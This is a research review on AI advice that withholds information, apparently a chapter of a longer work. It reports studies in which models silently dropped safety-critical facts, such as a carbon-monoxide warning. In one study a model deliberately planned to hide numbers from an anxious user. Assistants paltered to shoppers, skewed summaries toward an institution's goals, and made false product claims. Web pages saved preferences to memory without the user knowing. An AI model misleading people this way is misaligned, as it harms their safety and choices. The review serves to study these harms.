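*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) describes someone with a petrol generator and an attached garage who asks, during a power cut, where to put the generator out of the rain. The vital fact is that generators give off carbon monoxide, so nobody should run one in a garage or near a window. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had this information, since its 333-word answer opened with a warning against running the generator indoors or in the garage.

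AI assistants with memory save notes about their users and apply them to later questions. When the notes included a preference for short, simple answers, the same model wrote only 23 words, suggesting a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house, the garage and any windows or doors. Leaving out the reason for the distance is mostly brevity, because the distance protects the user anyway. The answer still isn't very good, since few covered porches are that far from a house, and a reader who doesn't know about the gas may decide that the porch matters more than the distance. When the notes also ruled out warnings, the model answered, "Under an eave or awning." This answer meets all three conditions, and following it could be fatal.

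A long answer can fail in the same way. In an example from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopper who must have a HEPA filter asks which of three vacuum cleaners has one and which of those is cheapest. The assistant's product data lists the filter for the $302 and $363 models but gives no filter type for the $268 one. In well over 100 words, the assistant recommends the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet" the requirement, praises its price and bagless design, and calls the $302 model a great option that costs a bit more. It never mentions that the $302 model definitely has the filter. The only hint of the missing information is the word "may", which a shopper could easily miss.

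Liang and colleagues present this answer as paltering, but it also included a claim that the product data did not support, that the cheap model was popular with customers. Real answers often mix omissions with unsupported claims, which makes it hard to measure the effect of omissions alone.

The first condition is the hardest to apply, because the facts that would change a decision depend on who is deciding. For each question, Cahyono used a list of critical facts written in advance. Kim, Lee and Lee, whom Cahyono cites, call a fact critical if an AI model reading the answer makes a different decision when that fact is removed. A list can include facts that a particular user already knows, and the result of the removal test depends on what information the model already has.

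### How often models omit critical facts

Researchers have paid much less attention to omissions than to false statements. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the papers from a major 2025 conference on language technology and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission. One reason is that false statements are easier to find. A checker can split a text into claims and test each one, but finding an omission requires knowing what the text should have included.

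The neglect could harm patients in medicine. Reiter reports that Wu and colleagues evaluated language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases in 2025. The models gave responses that could cause serious harm in 23% of the cases, and 76% of these were omissions.

Cahyono's benchmark, from November 2026, measured omissions across 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money, law and safety. Each question had two or three critical facts. An answer counted as missing one only if two AI judges both found it absent. The only difference between the two columns below is a single saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers":

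| Model | Answers missing a critical fact, no such note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

The note raised the rate in all five models. Depending on the model, neither judge saw any sign of a gap in 78% to 96% of the answers that missed a critical fact.

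Models miss critical facts more often when they are given notes about the user's preferences and anxieties, and most of the increase seems to come from shorter answers. Across several kinds of notes, models missed a critical fact 14 percentage points more often with a note than without one, but only 3 points more often when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. Models also cut optional facts more heavily than critical ones. Gemini's answers included 88% of the critical facts without the notes and 70% with them, while the share of optional facts they included fell from 45% to 23%.

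Users who ask for short answers have to some extent chosen to receive less information, but a person who once asked for brevity probably wasn't thinking about carbon monoxide. Omissions also rose when nobody had asked for brevity. In three of the five models, notes that the user gets anxious about detailed information and is bad with numbers raised the omission rate by 7 to 12 points, compared with irrelevant notes of similar length.

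Some omissions were clearly deliberate. With the notes about anxiety, 78% of DeepSeek's working texts included a decision to leave out information because of the user, compared with 1% without them. For one user about to complete the purchase of a house near a river, the working text included a plan to avoid numbers, and the answer left out that flood cover usually starts only after 30 days. The plans usually mentioned "numbers" or "scary details" in general, so the model may have left out critical information without identifying it as critical.

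Cahyono also found that text written by other people, such as a web page the assistant summarises, can make some models save a preference to memory without the user's knowledge, so these users have not agreed to shorter answers.

The exact rates are uncertain. An AI model wrote the lists of critical facts, another checked them, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the 25 subject areas. All five models were also inexpensive. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because every condition used the same questions and lists.

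### Including every fact but changing the order and wording

In *JANUS* (June 2026), Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou tested whether an institution's goals make models omit unfavourable facts. They gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a product, policy or other option and three against it. The models wrote one summary with neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more families to join its insurance plan.

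Models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the others. The goals affected order and wording more. A favourable fact came before an unfavourable one about 11 percentage points more often, and the wording became more favourable in all 12 configurations. One summary described an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs as "just $8,900" and the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net".

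The averages slightly understate the importance of the omissions, because one missing fact can matter more to a user than the other five. The share of summaries missing at least one of the six facts rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

The order and wording could also mislead people. Two annotators compared neutral and promotional summaries without knowing which was which. They judged that the promotional summary gave a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the smallest. This difference supports the measure, but two annotators' opinions don't show how users would decide.

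These results are compatible with Cahyono's. Giannouris and colleagues gave the model six short facts to summarize, so leaving one out saved little space. In Cahyono's benchmark, the models had to supply the critical facts from their own knowledge while trying to keep the answer short. A chatbot that recommends a savings fund is often in a situation like the one in Cahyono's benchmark, because it has far more information available than fits in an answer.

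### What omissions do to choices

Users may already know the facts an assistant omits, or look them up, so a high rate of omission doesn't show that they choose worse. The most direct estimate of the effect on choices comes from *Machine Bullshit*, which examined how training a model to satisfy users changed the harm from misleading answers. In its shopping scenarios, a shopper needs a particular feature and depends on the assistant to learn which products have it. The shopper scores −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that has it.

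Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate the loss associated with paltering, controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. Before the training, scores were 0.49 lower when answers contained paltering than when they did not. After the training, they were 0.89 lower, almost the difference between making the best purchase and buying nothing. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

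The shoppers were probably simulated, although the paper describes their decisions as human. In its own two human studies, people only judged whether texts were misleading. The scenarios and scores come from an earlier study by the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper in the main experiments.

The 0.89 is also an association, not the measured effect of removing a fact. When no product had the required feature, the shopper could not have scored above 0 even with an honest answer, and the assistant may have paltered more often in those cases. Another AI model judged which answers contained paltering. It matched the majority of human readers on 70% of a sample, and the readers agreed with each other only slightly.

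The earlier study included a separate experiment with 200 real people. Half used an assistant trained on ratings that evaluators gave right after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings that evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
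| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returning the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned whether the product met their needs, so they apparently could not tell during the conversation that one was misleading them. This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can miss serious faults in advice. It is weaker evidence about omissions, because the two assistants differed in many ways, and the first had also learned to make false claims, such as that a television had a feature it lacked.

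Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego, study in which 70 people read either original customer reviews of products or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading summaries of positive reviews and in 52.3% after reading the originals.

Besides leaving things out, a summary changes the length, order and tone of a review, any of which could have raised purchase intentions. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that its four models most often changed the tone of product reviews from positive to neutral, which should make people less eager to buy. In one example, the summary of a tablet review kept the complaints about storage and battery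 life but dropped the remarks that the tablet was fast, light and usually enjoyable. The large increase in purchase intentions may therefore depend on which reviews the researchers selected for the 70 participants.

### The missing experiment

The cleanest test would be to give everyone the same AI advice, but leave out one decisive fact for half of them, and compare their choices. Such experiments appear to be rare, and none of the studies above did this with human participants. In the closest experiment, by Sah and Read, students were much more willing to choose the worst doctor when the doctor's profile left two unfavourable facts blank than when it showed them. A blank space in a table is easier to notice than a sentence missing from a paragraph, so an omission by a chatbot could have a larger effect, though chatbot users can ask follow-up questions.

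Cahyono ran a version of the experiment in which GPT-6 Luna played the user. It read each answer and made a plan, and another model judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed. The omissions made little difference to the share of bad plans, which was 20% with neutral memory and between 20% and 23% in the other conditions. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.04), which could easily happen by chance among six tests.

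Cahyono explains this by suggesting that a capable model fills the gaps from its own knowledge. The model also became less confident after very short answers and nearly always said it would check before acting. A person who already knows about carbon monoxide would also be safe after reading "Under an eave or awning." But people often ask for advice because they don't know such things, so, as Cahyono acknowledges, the result is weak evidence of how they would choose.

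A good experiment would also vary whether the recommendation is right. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges 0.2% to some people and a similar fund that charges 1.5% to others, without mentioning the charges. If the answers are otherwise alike, people have no basis for accepting the first recommendation more often than the second. The omission would make people less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, even if they accepted just as many overall, so an experiment that measured only acceptance would miss the harm.

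### Flagging gaps and listing the essentials first

Cahyono tested two remedies in a demanding case, where the notes described an anxious user who preferred short answers and the question ended with a request to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to omit anything that could change the user's decision or affect their safety, money or legal position, and to state in one line if the answer left out details.

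The second remedy had two steps. The model first listed one to three points the user must know, using the question and the relevant facts but not the notes about the user's preferences. It then wrote a simple answer that had to include those points.

The table shows the share of answers missing a critical fact, with the share that did so silently in brackets:

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Essentials listed first |
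|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (54%) | 58% (5%) | 44% (3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% (39%) | 31% (8%) | 19% (0%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% (19%) | 26% (3%) | 16% (1%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% (22%) | 26% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% (18%) | 13% (2%) | 10% (1%) |

The instruction mainly turned silent omissions into disclosed ones. Averaged over the five models, silent omissions fell from 30% to 5% of answers, but the share of answers missing a critical fact fell only from 40% to 31%. Listing the essentials first took one extra call to the model and reduced that share to 21%, still well above the 8% average with neutral memory and no request for simplicity.

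The low rates of silent omission after the second remedy are less impressive than they look, because the prompt told the model to end every answer with a line saying that the user could ask for more details. The line appears even when the answer lacks nothing critical, so users may learn to ignore it. It also doesn't tell them what to ask. Someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning has no reason to ask for more details about generators. A line saying that the answer leaves out safety rules would be more useful, especially since people's reactions to a stated omission depend on how it is worded.

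Instructions can also reduce one-sided wording. Giannouris and colleagues told two small models with promotional goals not to omit facts or soften their practical meaning. This reduced the shift toward favourable wording by almost two thirds in both models. But a company using a chatbot to promote its products has little reason to add such an instruction.

Fixing one kind of distortion in a summary can worsen another. Alessa and colleagues had a model summarise the beginning, middle and end of each review separately and then combine the three summaries. The combined summaries covered more of the text, but the share of them that favoured the beginning of the review over the middle rose from 7% to 15%.

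A separate AI checker could look for omissions before the user sees the answer, but current evidence on such checks is discouraging. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models can detect misleading omissions in news previews. General open models missed many of them, while reasoning models caught more but also raised more false alarms. Cahyono's judges had an easier task because they had a list of facts to look for. A checker for ordinary chatbot answers would first have to work out which facts the answer should include, which is the step that the answering model got wrong.

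## Withholding the recommendation or its accuracy

An AI system can also leave out the recommendation itself. Whether this helps depends partly on what people do with an answer they can't judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people.

### How an available answer replaces "I don't know"

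The researchers asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult an AI system. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, and the system's model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with access to it declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The percentages below are shares of all six questions:

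| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid, advice always shown | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid, advice always shown | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, access to AI cut right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, because filling in blanks could not have lowered the number of right answers. People also became much more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 among unpaid participants and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid ones.

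Payment made people consult the AI a little less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and answer more accurately when they had access to it. Even when paid, people with access to the AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

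Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But participants had not been told this. Three newer models that the researchers tested on the same questions all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to a good chatbot could reasonably have expected correct answers. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer. Some of the drop in declining may therefore come from people who would have skipped a question but found the AI's answer easy to copy.

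### An adviser that skips some decisions

None of these experiments tested an AI system that could answer "I don't know." Abstaining can prevent unreliable answers, but its value depends on whether people still follow the advice they do get.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones, and the AI recommended only good options. One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of them, after being told that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial.

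In fact, the researchers chose the two skipped decisions at random. The remaining advice was therefore no better than the advice in the other group, and any difference had to come from how people reacted to an adviser that sometimes abstained. On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation for a good option they had not chosen. The table shows how often they switched to it:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
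|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financial experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between "experts" and non-experts, though the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. The "experts" were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest. How well participants actually chose did not predict how they reacted to abstention.

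Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. Those whose first answer was a poor option accepted advice at similar rates before any skipped decision (61% with abstention and 57% without). Afterwards, the rates were 67% with abstention and 41% without. These percentages come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the mental effort experts need to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion. Experts did report less mental burden with abstention (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 without it), while other people reported no change. But in the statistical model, lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, a small part of the 15-point difference. The estimated remaining effect is almost zero, but only because the model uses a single estimate for experts and everyone else, so a rise among experts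 and a fall among everyone else would largely cancel out.

The group that always received advice also had reason to be annoyed, because on two decisions the AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements put experts off, but the study included few experts.

A larger gap is that the AI never gave bad advice. The experiment shows that abstention can make some people more receptive to advice, but they might have become just as receptive to wrong advice.

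### Why a missing prediction can look like reassurance

A system can also withhold just one part of its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated fictionalised versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) often cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

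Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, some saw the AI's prediction for all three causes. For others, the system hid predictions likely to do harm and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers identified these predictions from the patients' known diagnoses, and about 89% of the hidden ones were wrong. Real systems don't know the diagnosis in advance, so they would choose less well. The table covers only the predictions marked as harmful:

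| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy by preventing unneeded treatments. But when the system wrongly predicted that a patient with pneumonia was unlikely to have it, clinicians missed the needed treatment about as often whether the system hid the prediction or showed it.

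Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure. The AI rates heart failure as likely and COPD as unlikely, and defers on pneumonia. A clinician may take this to mean that the AI found no pneumonia, or may think less about pneumonia because the screen shows heart failure, which already explains the patient's breathlessness. In both cases the patient may go without antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations, even though the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

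The results only partly fit the idea that clinicians read a hidden prediction as a negative finding. If they had, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but the rates were almost equal. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later missed treatments. Comparing the two groups with AI avoids this problem, but it shows only that hiding the predictions failed to reduce missed treatments.

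Clinicians who had never used such tools at work accounted for most of the increase. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with hidden predictions than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for clinicians who had used such tools. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

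### Advice on request or after disagreement

Another approach is to hold advice back until the user needs it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time.

In one experiment, 80 people could request the AI's judgement by pressing a key, which they did for about 27% of the pairs. They tended to follow advice they had requested, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the advice was always on the screen.

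In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's judgement but could request a score for how similar the faces were. They followed the AI less on the pairs for which they requested the score. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request a judgement when they are undecided and a score when they doubt the judgement.

In the last experiment, 86 people answered alone and saw the AI's judgement only if it contradicted theirs. The researchers conclude that withholding advice in these ways can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. By their figures, people rejected about 41% of the correct advice they saw, compared with 6% when advice was always visible.

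This comparison exaggerates the cost, because people saw only advice that they had already disagreed with. Counting every decision gives a different picture:

| Share of all decisions | Advice always visible | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
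| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

People made fewer mistakes of the first two kinds when they saw the AI's advice only if their own answer differed from it. But when a person and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted the person to look again. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

### A rule for when to show advice

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, derive a general rule for deciding which cases should come with advice or other support information. It depends on how much the information reduces the user's chance of making a mistake:

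value of information = error rate without the information − error rate with it

The system should show the information when this value reaches a threshold. If showing it uses no resources, the threshold is zero. If the system can show it in only half of all cases, the threshold rises until only the half with the highest values qualifies, provided those values are positive.

Suppose a system handles 100 cases of each of four types:

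| Type of case | Mistakes without advice | Mistakes with advice | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 25 points |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 points |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 points |
| D | 20 | 35 | −15 points |

Never showing advice leads to 100 mistakes, and always showing it leads to 76. If the system can advise on only half of the cases, it should advise on types A and B, which leaves 65 mistakes. With no limit, it should also advise on type C, which leaves 61. Advising on the three types that people find hardest, A, B and D, leaves 80 mistakes, more than always showing advice. Difficulty is a poor guide to when to show advice because advice can increase mistakes on hard cases, as it does on type D.

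Nobody can observe the value directly, because a person can't make the same decision for the first time both with and without advice. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated it from different people who judged the same cases, some with advice and some without. On a task of spotting fraudulent emails, people were right 79% of the time without AI predictions and 76% with them. Showing predictions only where the estimated value was high raised accuracy to about 81%. On a task of recognising blurred or noisy images, AI predictions raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and choosing when to show them added at most one more percentage point.

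These estimates assume that people behave the same way when a system withholds advice as when there is no system, but the trial with clinicians suggests that they may not. Accuracy was 50% with harmful predictions and 62% without AI, so the expected gain from hiding those predictions was 12 percentage points. The actual gain was 5. A better estimate would come from people who know that the system is withholding advice.

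The researchers also compared their rule with letting people request support, in two studies with 545 people. With the rule, people were right more often about images (80%, compared with 77%), but there was no significant difference for emails (82% and 83%). In the email study, people followed 96% of the predictions they had requested but only 85% of those that appeared automatically. Unrequested advice may be less welcome, but people may also have requested predictions mainly when they had no firm opinion.

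### A chatbot that asks questions instead of answering

A chatbot can also try to help the user think without giving its recommendation. This withholds more than a partial explanation does, because the user never learns what the system would choose. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested this idea in an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, who worked through problems known to produce biased decisions (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025).

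One group had no AI, and another could choose to consult a chatbot based on Gemini Flash 2.5. A third group had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but its chatbot had instructions to ask open questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" and to give no answers.

In one problem, participants had already paid for a hotel meeting room when a better room became available for free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room if they had paid $300 than if they had paid $30, although neither payment was refundable. The compulsory chatbot that gave answers reduced this gap to 16 points. The chatbot that only asked questions did not significantly change the gap, nor did it make a significant difference in two other problems where the answering chatbot helped, one about judging a decision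 by its result and one about being swayed by an irrelevant number.

Giving answers could also backfire. The answering chatbot made people more susceptible to a sales trick in which shops add an inferior option to make an expensive one look attractive. In user testing, the chatbot correctly identified the trick but still recommended the expensive option.

The reflective chatbot had its clearest effect on a moral question. Far more people approve of diverting a train so that it kills one person instead of five than of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. The chatbot narrowed this gap by about 14 percentage points. BIT suggests that it led people to notice the similarity between the two cases. But more consistent answers are not necessarily better, since there may be good moral reasons to treat the cases differently.

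Many people dropped out, which weakens all these comparisons. Among attentive participants, 94% finished without AI, 70% finished with the compulsory chatbot that gave answers, and 65% finished with the reflective one. Those who finished were younger and less often employed than those who left. BIT calculates that, under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The dropout rate also points to a practical problem, because people who find a reflective chatbot tiresome can switch to one that gives answers.

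### Telling users how accurate the system is

An adviser can give a recommendation on every case without saying how often it is right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this omission with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

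The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, which gave advisers with 20%, 40% and 60% accuracy. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch:

| AI's accuracy | Final accuracy when undisclosed | Final accuracy when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fell below people's own accuracy | No such fall |
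| 40% | No significant change | No improvement |
| 60% | Rose | Rose |

Disclosure therefore mattered most for the worst adviser. Participants generally expected the AI to be good at detecting lies, so they relied too much on a bad adviser until they learned its accuracy. The 60% adviser roughly met their expectations, and disclosure hardly changed how often they followed it. Participants had no reason to see the missing figure as a bad sign, because the experimenters had withheld it, so the suspicion that unravelling would predict towards an adviser of unknown quality was not warranted here.

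The disclosure was also unusually informative. Participants with the worst adviser learned that it was right about exactly one of the five transcripts in front of them, though not which one. A real accuracy figure comes from past cases that may differ from the user's own. A single accuracy rate can help people decide how often to follow a system, but they need other information to decide which of its recommendations to follow.

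In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an accuracy figure is misleading. In each of 30 rounds, 330 participants either judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review themselves or delegated the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score from testing. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because poor training data made these fail outside the test.

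Whether such a score is useful depends on how many of the available systems are bad. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With four good systems and six bad ones, a randomly chosen system would be right 45% of the time and one with a high score 65% of the time, so delegating is worthwhile only with the score. With one good system and nine bad ones, even a system with a high score would be right only 34% of the time, so people should ignore the score and decide for themselves.

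Participants used the scores to avoid many bad systems, and earned more unless bad systems were very common. But the scores did not change how often they delegated. Without any information, people delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned slowly from seeing whether each decision was right.

A final group of 30 people saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together identified the good system. They avoided the bad ones, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned roughly 20% less than they could have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason, but each right answer earned the same amount, so even a cautious person should have preferred the option more likely to be right. It seems more likely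 that people doubted the labels or wanted to make the decisions themselves.

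## Why framing might change reliance

Most experiments on explanations show whether people follow advice more often, but not why. A medical student who accepts an AI's recommendation of the wrong drug after reading a paragraph of reasons may have found the reasons convincing, or may have barely read them and assumed that a system able to write such a paragraph must know its subject. This matters to designers because correcting faulty arguments could help a student who is persuaded by the reasons, but would do little for one who barely reads them.

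### Six possible mechanisms

The simplest possibility is that people weigh the argument as evidence. To do so usefully, they must read it and know enough to judge it, and convincing arguments must accompany right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a recommendation is right are 4 to 1. After a convincing argument, the odds become:

new odds = 4 × (share of right advice with a convincing argument ÷ share of wrong advice with one)

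If the shares are 90% and 30%, the new odds are 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If both shares are 90%, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a convincing argument is no reason to follow the advice more. A reader who doesn't know how easily the chatbot argues for wrong answers may follow it more anyway, and so accept more wrong advice even after reading the arguments carefully. If readers weigh the content, a bad argument should persuade them less than a good one of the same length and tone.

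People may instead treat the presence or length of an explanation as a sign of competence. Human advisers who can explain their advice often know more than those who can't, and users may apply the same rule to machines without examining what the explanation contains. If so, an explanation with no content should increase reliance about as much as a real one.

The cost-benefit account, which the maze experiments tested, is that people could find the errors but don't think checking is worth the effort. If this is right, higher rewards or easier checks should reduce over-reliance, even if the system seems just as competent as before.

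Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice to escape a dilemma. If so, adding an argument to a bare recommendation should make little difference, and any advice should have less effect when the choice is easy.

Users may also shift responsibility to the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, builds on the finding that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision. It argues that people increasingly see AI as an actor that can share responsibility, and that explaining how the AI reached its decision strengthens this impression. If so, users who know they will have to answer for the result should be harder to mislead. Comparing AI advice with a coin toss could separate this account from relief at having a dilemma settled, because a coin can settle a dilemma but can't be held responsible.

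Finally, people may judge the information they are given and overlook what is missing. An investor who reads three good reasons to buy a fund may never think about its charge. A button that revealed the charge would solve the problem if the only obstacle were the effort of looking it up, but it would help an investor who hadn't thought about the charge only if its label mentioned the charge.

### Explanations with no content

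A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some a placebo reason ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

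| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small requests and accept any reason, and that they consider the reason's content only when agreeing takes more effort. Later writers often left out the second part and cited the experiment as proof that the word "because" persuades people by itself.

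The evidence is too weak to conclude that giving an empty reason makes people more likely to agree to a favour. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points across small and large favours combined, with a standard error of about 11 points. The result for small favours comes from five more people agreeing in a group of 15. An experimenter who knew the hypothesis also ran half of the sessions.

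Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment with some changes in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the content of the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is reasonable, but the theory is hard to test unless it specifies when each happens.

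Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. Thirty people used a simulated nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. The placebo explanation was that the salad would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The real explanation mentioned calories, nutritional values and the mother's details, and came with the system's level of certainty.

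| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Median trust in the algorithm and its recommendations (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In this sample, the placebo changed behaviour as much as the real explanation did, but with ten people per group, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would occur by chance almost one time in ten. The placebo also had some content, since it included a promise of a better result from the salad. The four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother, while the four in the real-explanation group cited the system's high certainty. Both groups seem to have responded to something in the text they read, which fits the evidence account at least as well as the competence-cue account.

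Later experiments suggest that placebos affect attitudes more reliably than performance or behaviour. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension, then took a test without help. After each practice problem, one group read a real explanation, such as that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another read a placebo that only restated which age was best, and a third read no explanation. In the test, people missed the best age by an average of 3.05 years after placebos, 2.87 after no explanations and 2.52 after real ones. People were as satisfied with the agent that gave placebos as with the one that gave real explanations. The experiment measured learning, so it can't show whether placebos make people follow advice.

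*The Drawback of Insight* (2024) tested reliance more directly and found no significant difference in agreement with an AI classifier between no explanation, a placebo and a meaningful explanation. Shymanski and colleagues cite this study as showing that placebos strongly increased agreement, which doesn't match its reported result. Participants who were less comfortable with new technology agreed more often when the classifier gave no explanation, the opposite of what the competence-cue account predicts.

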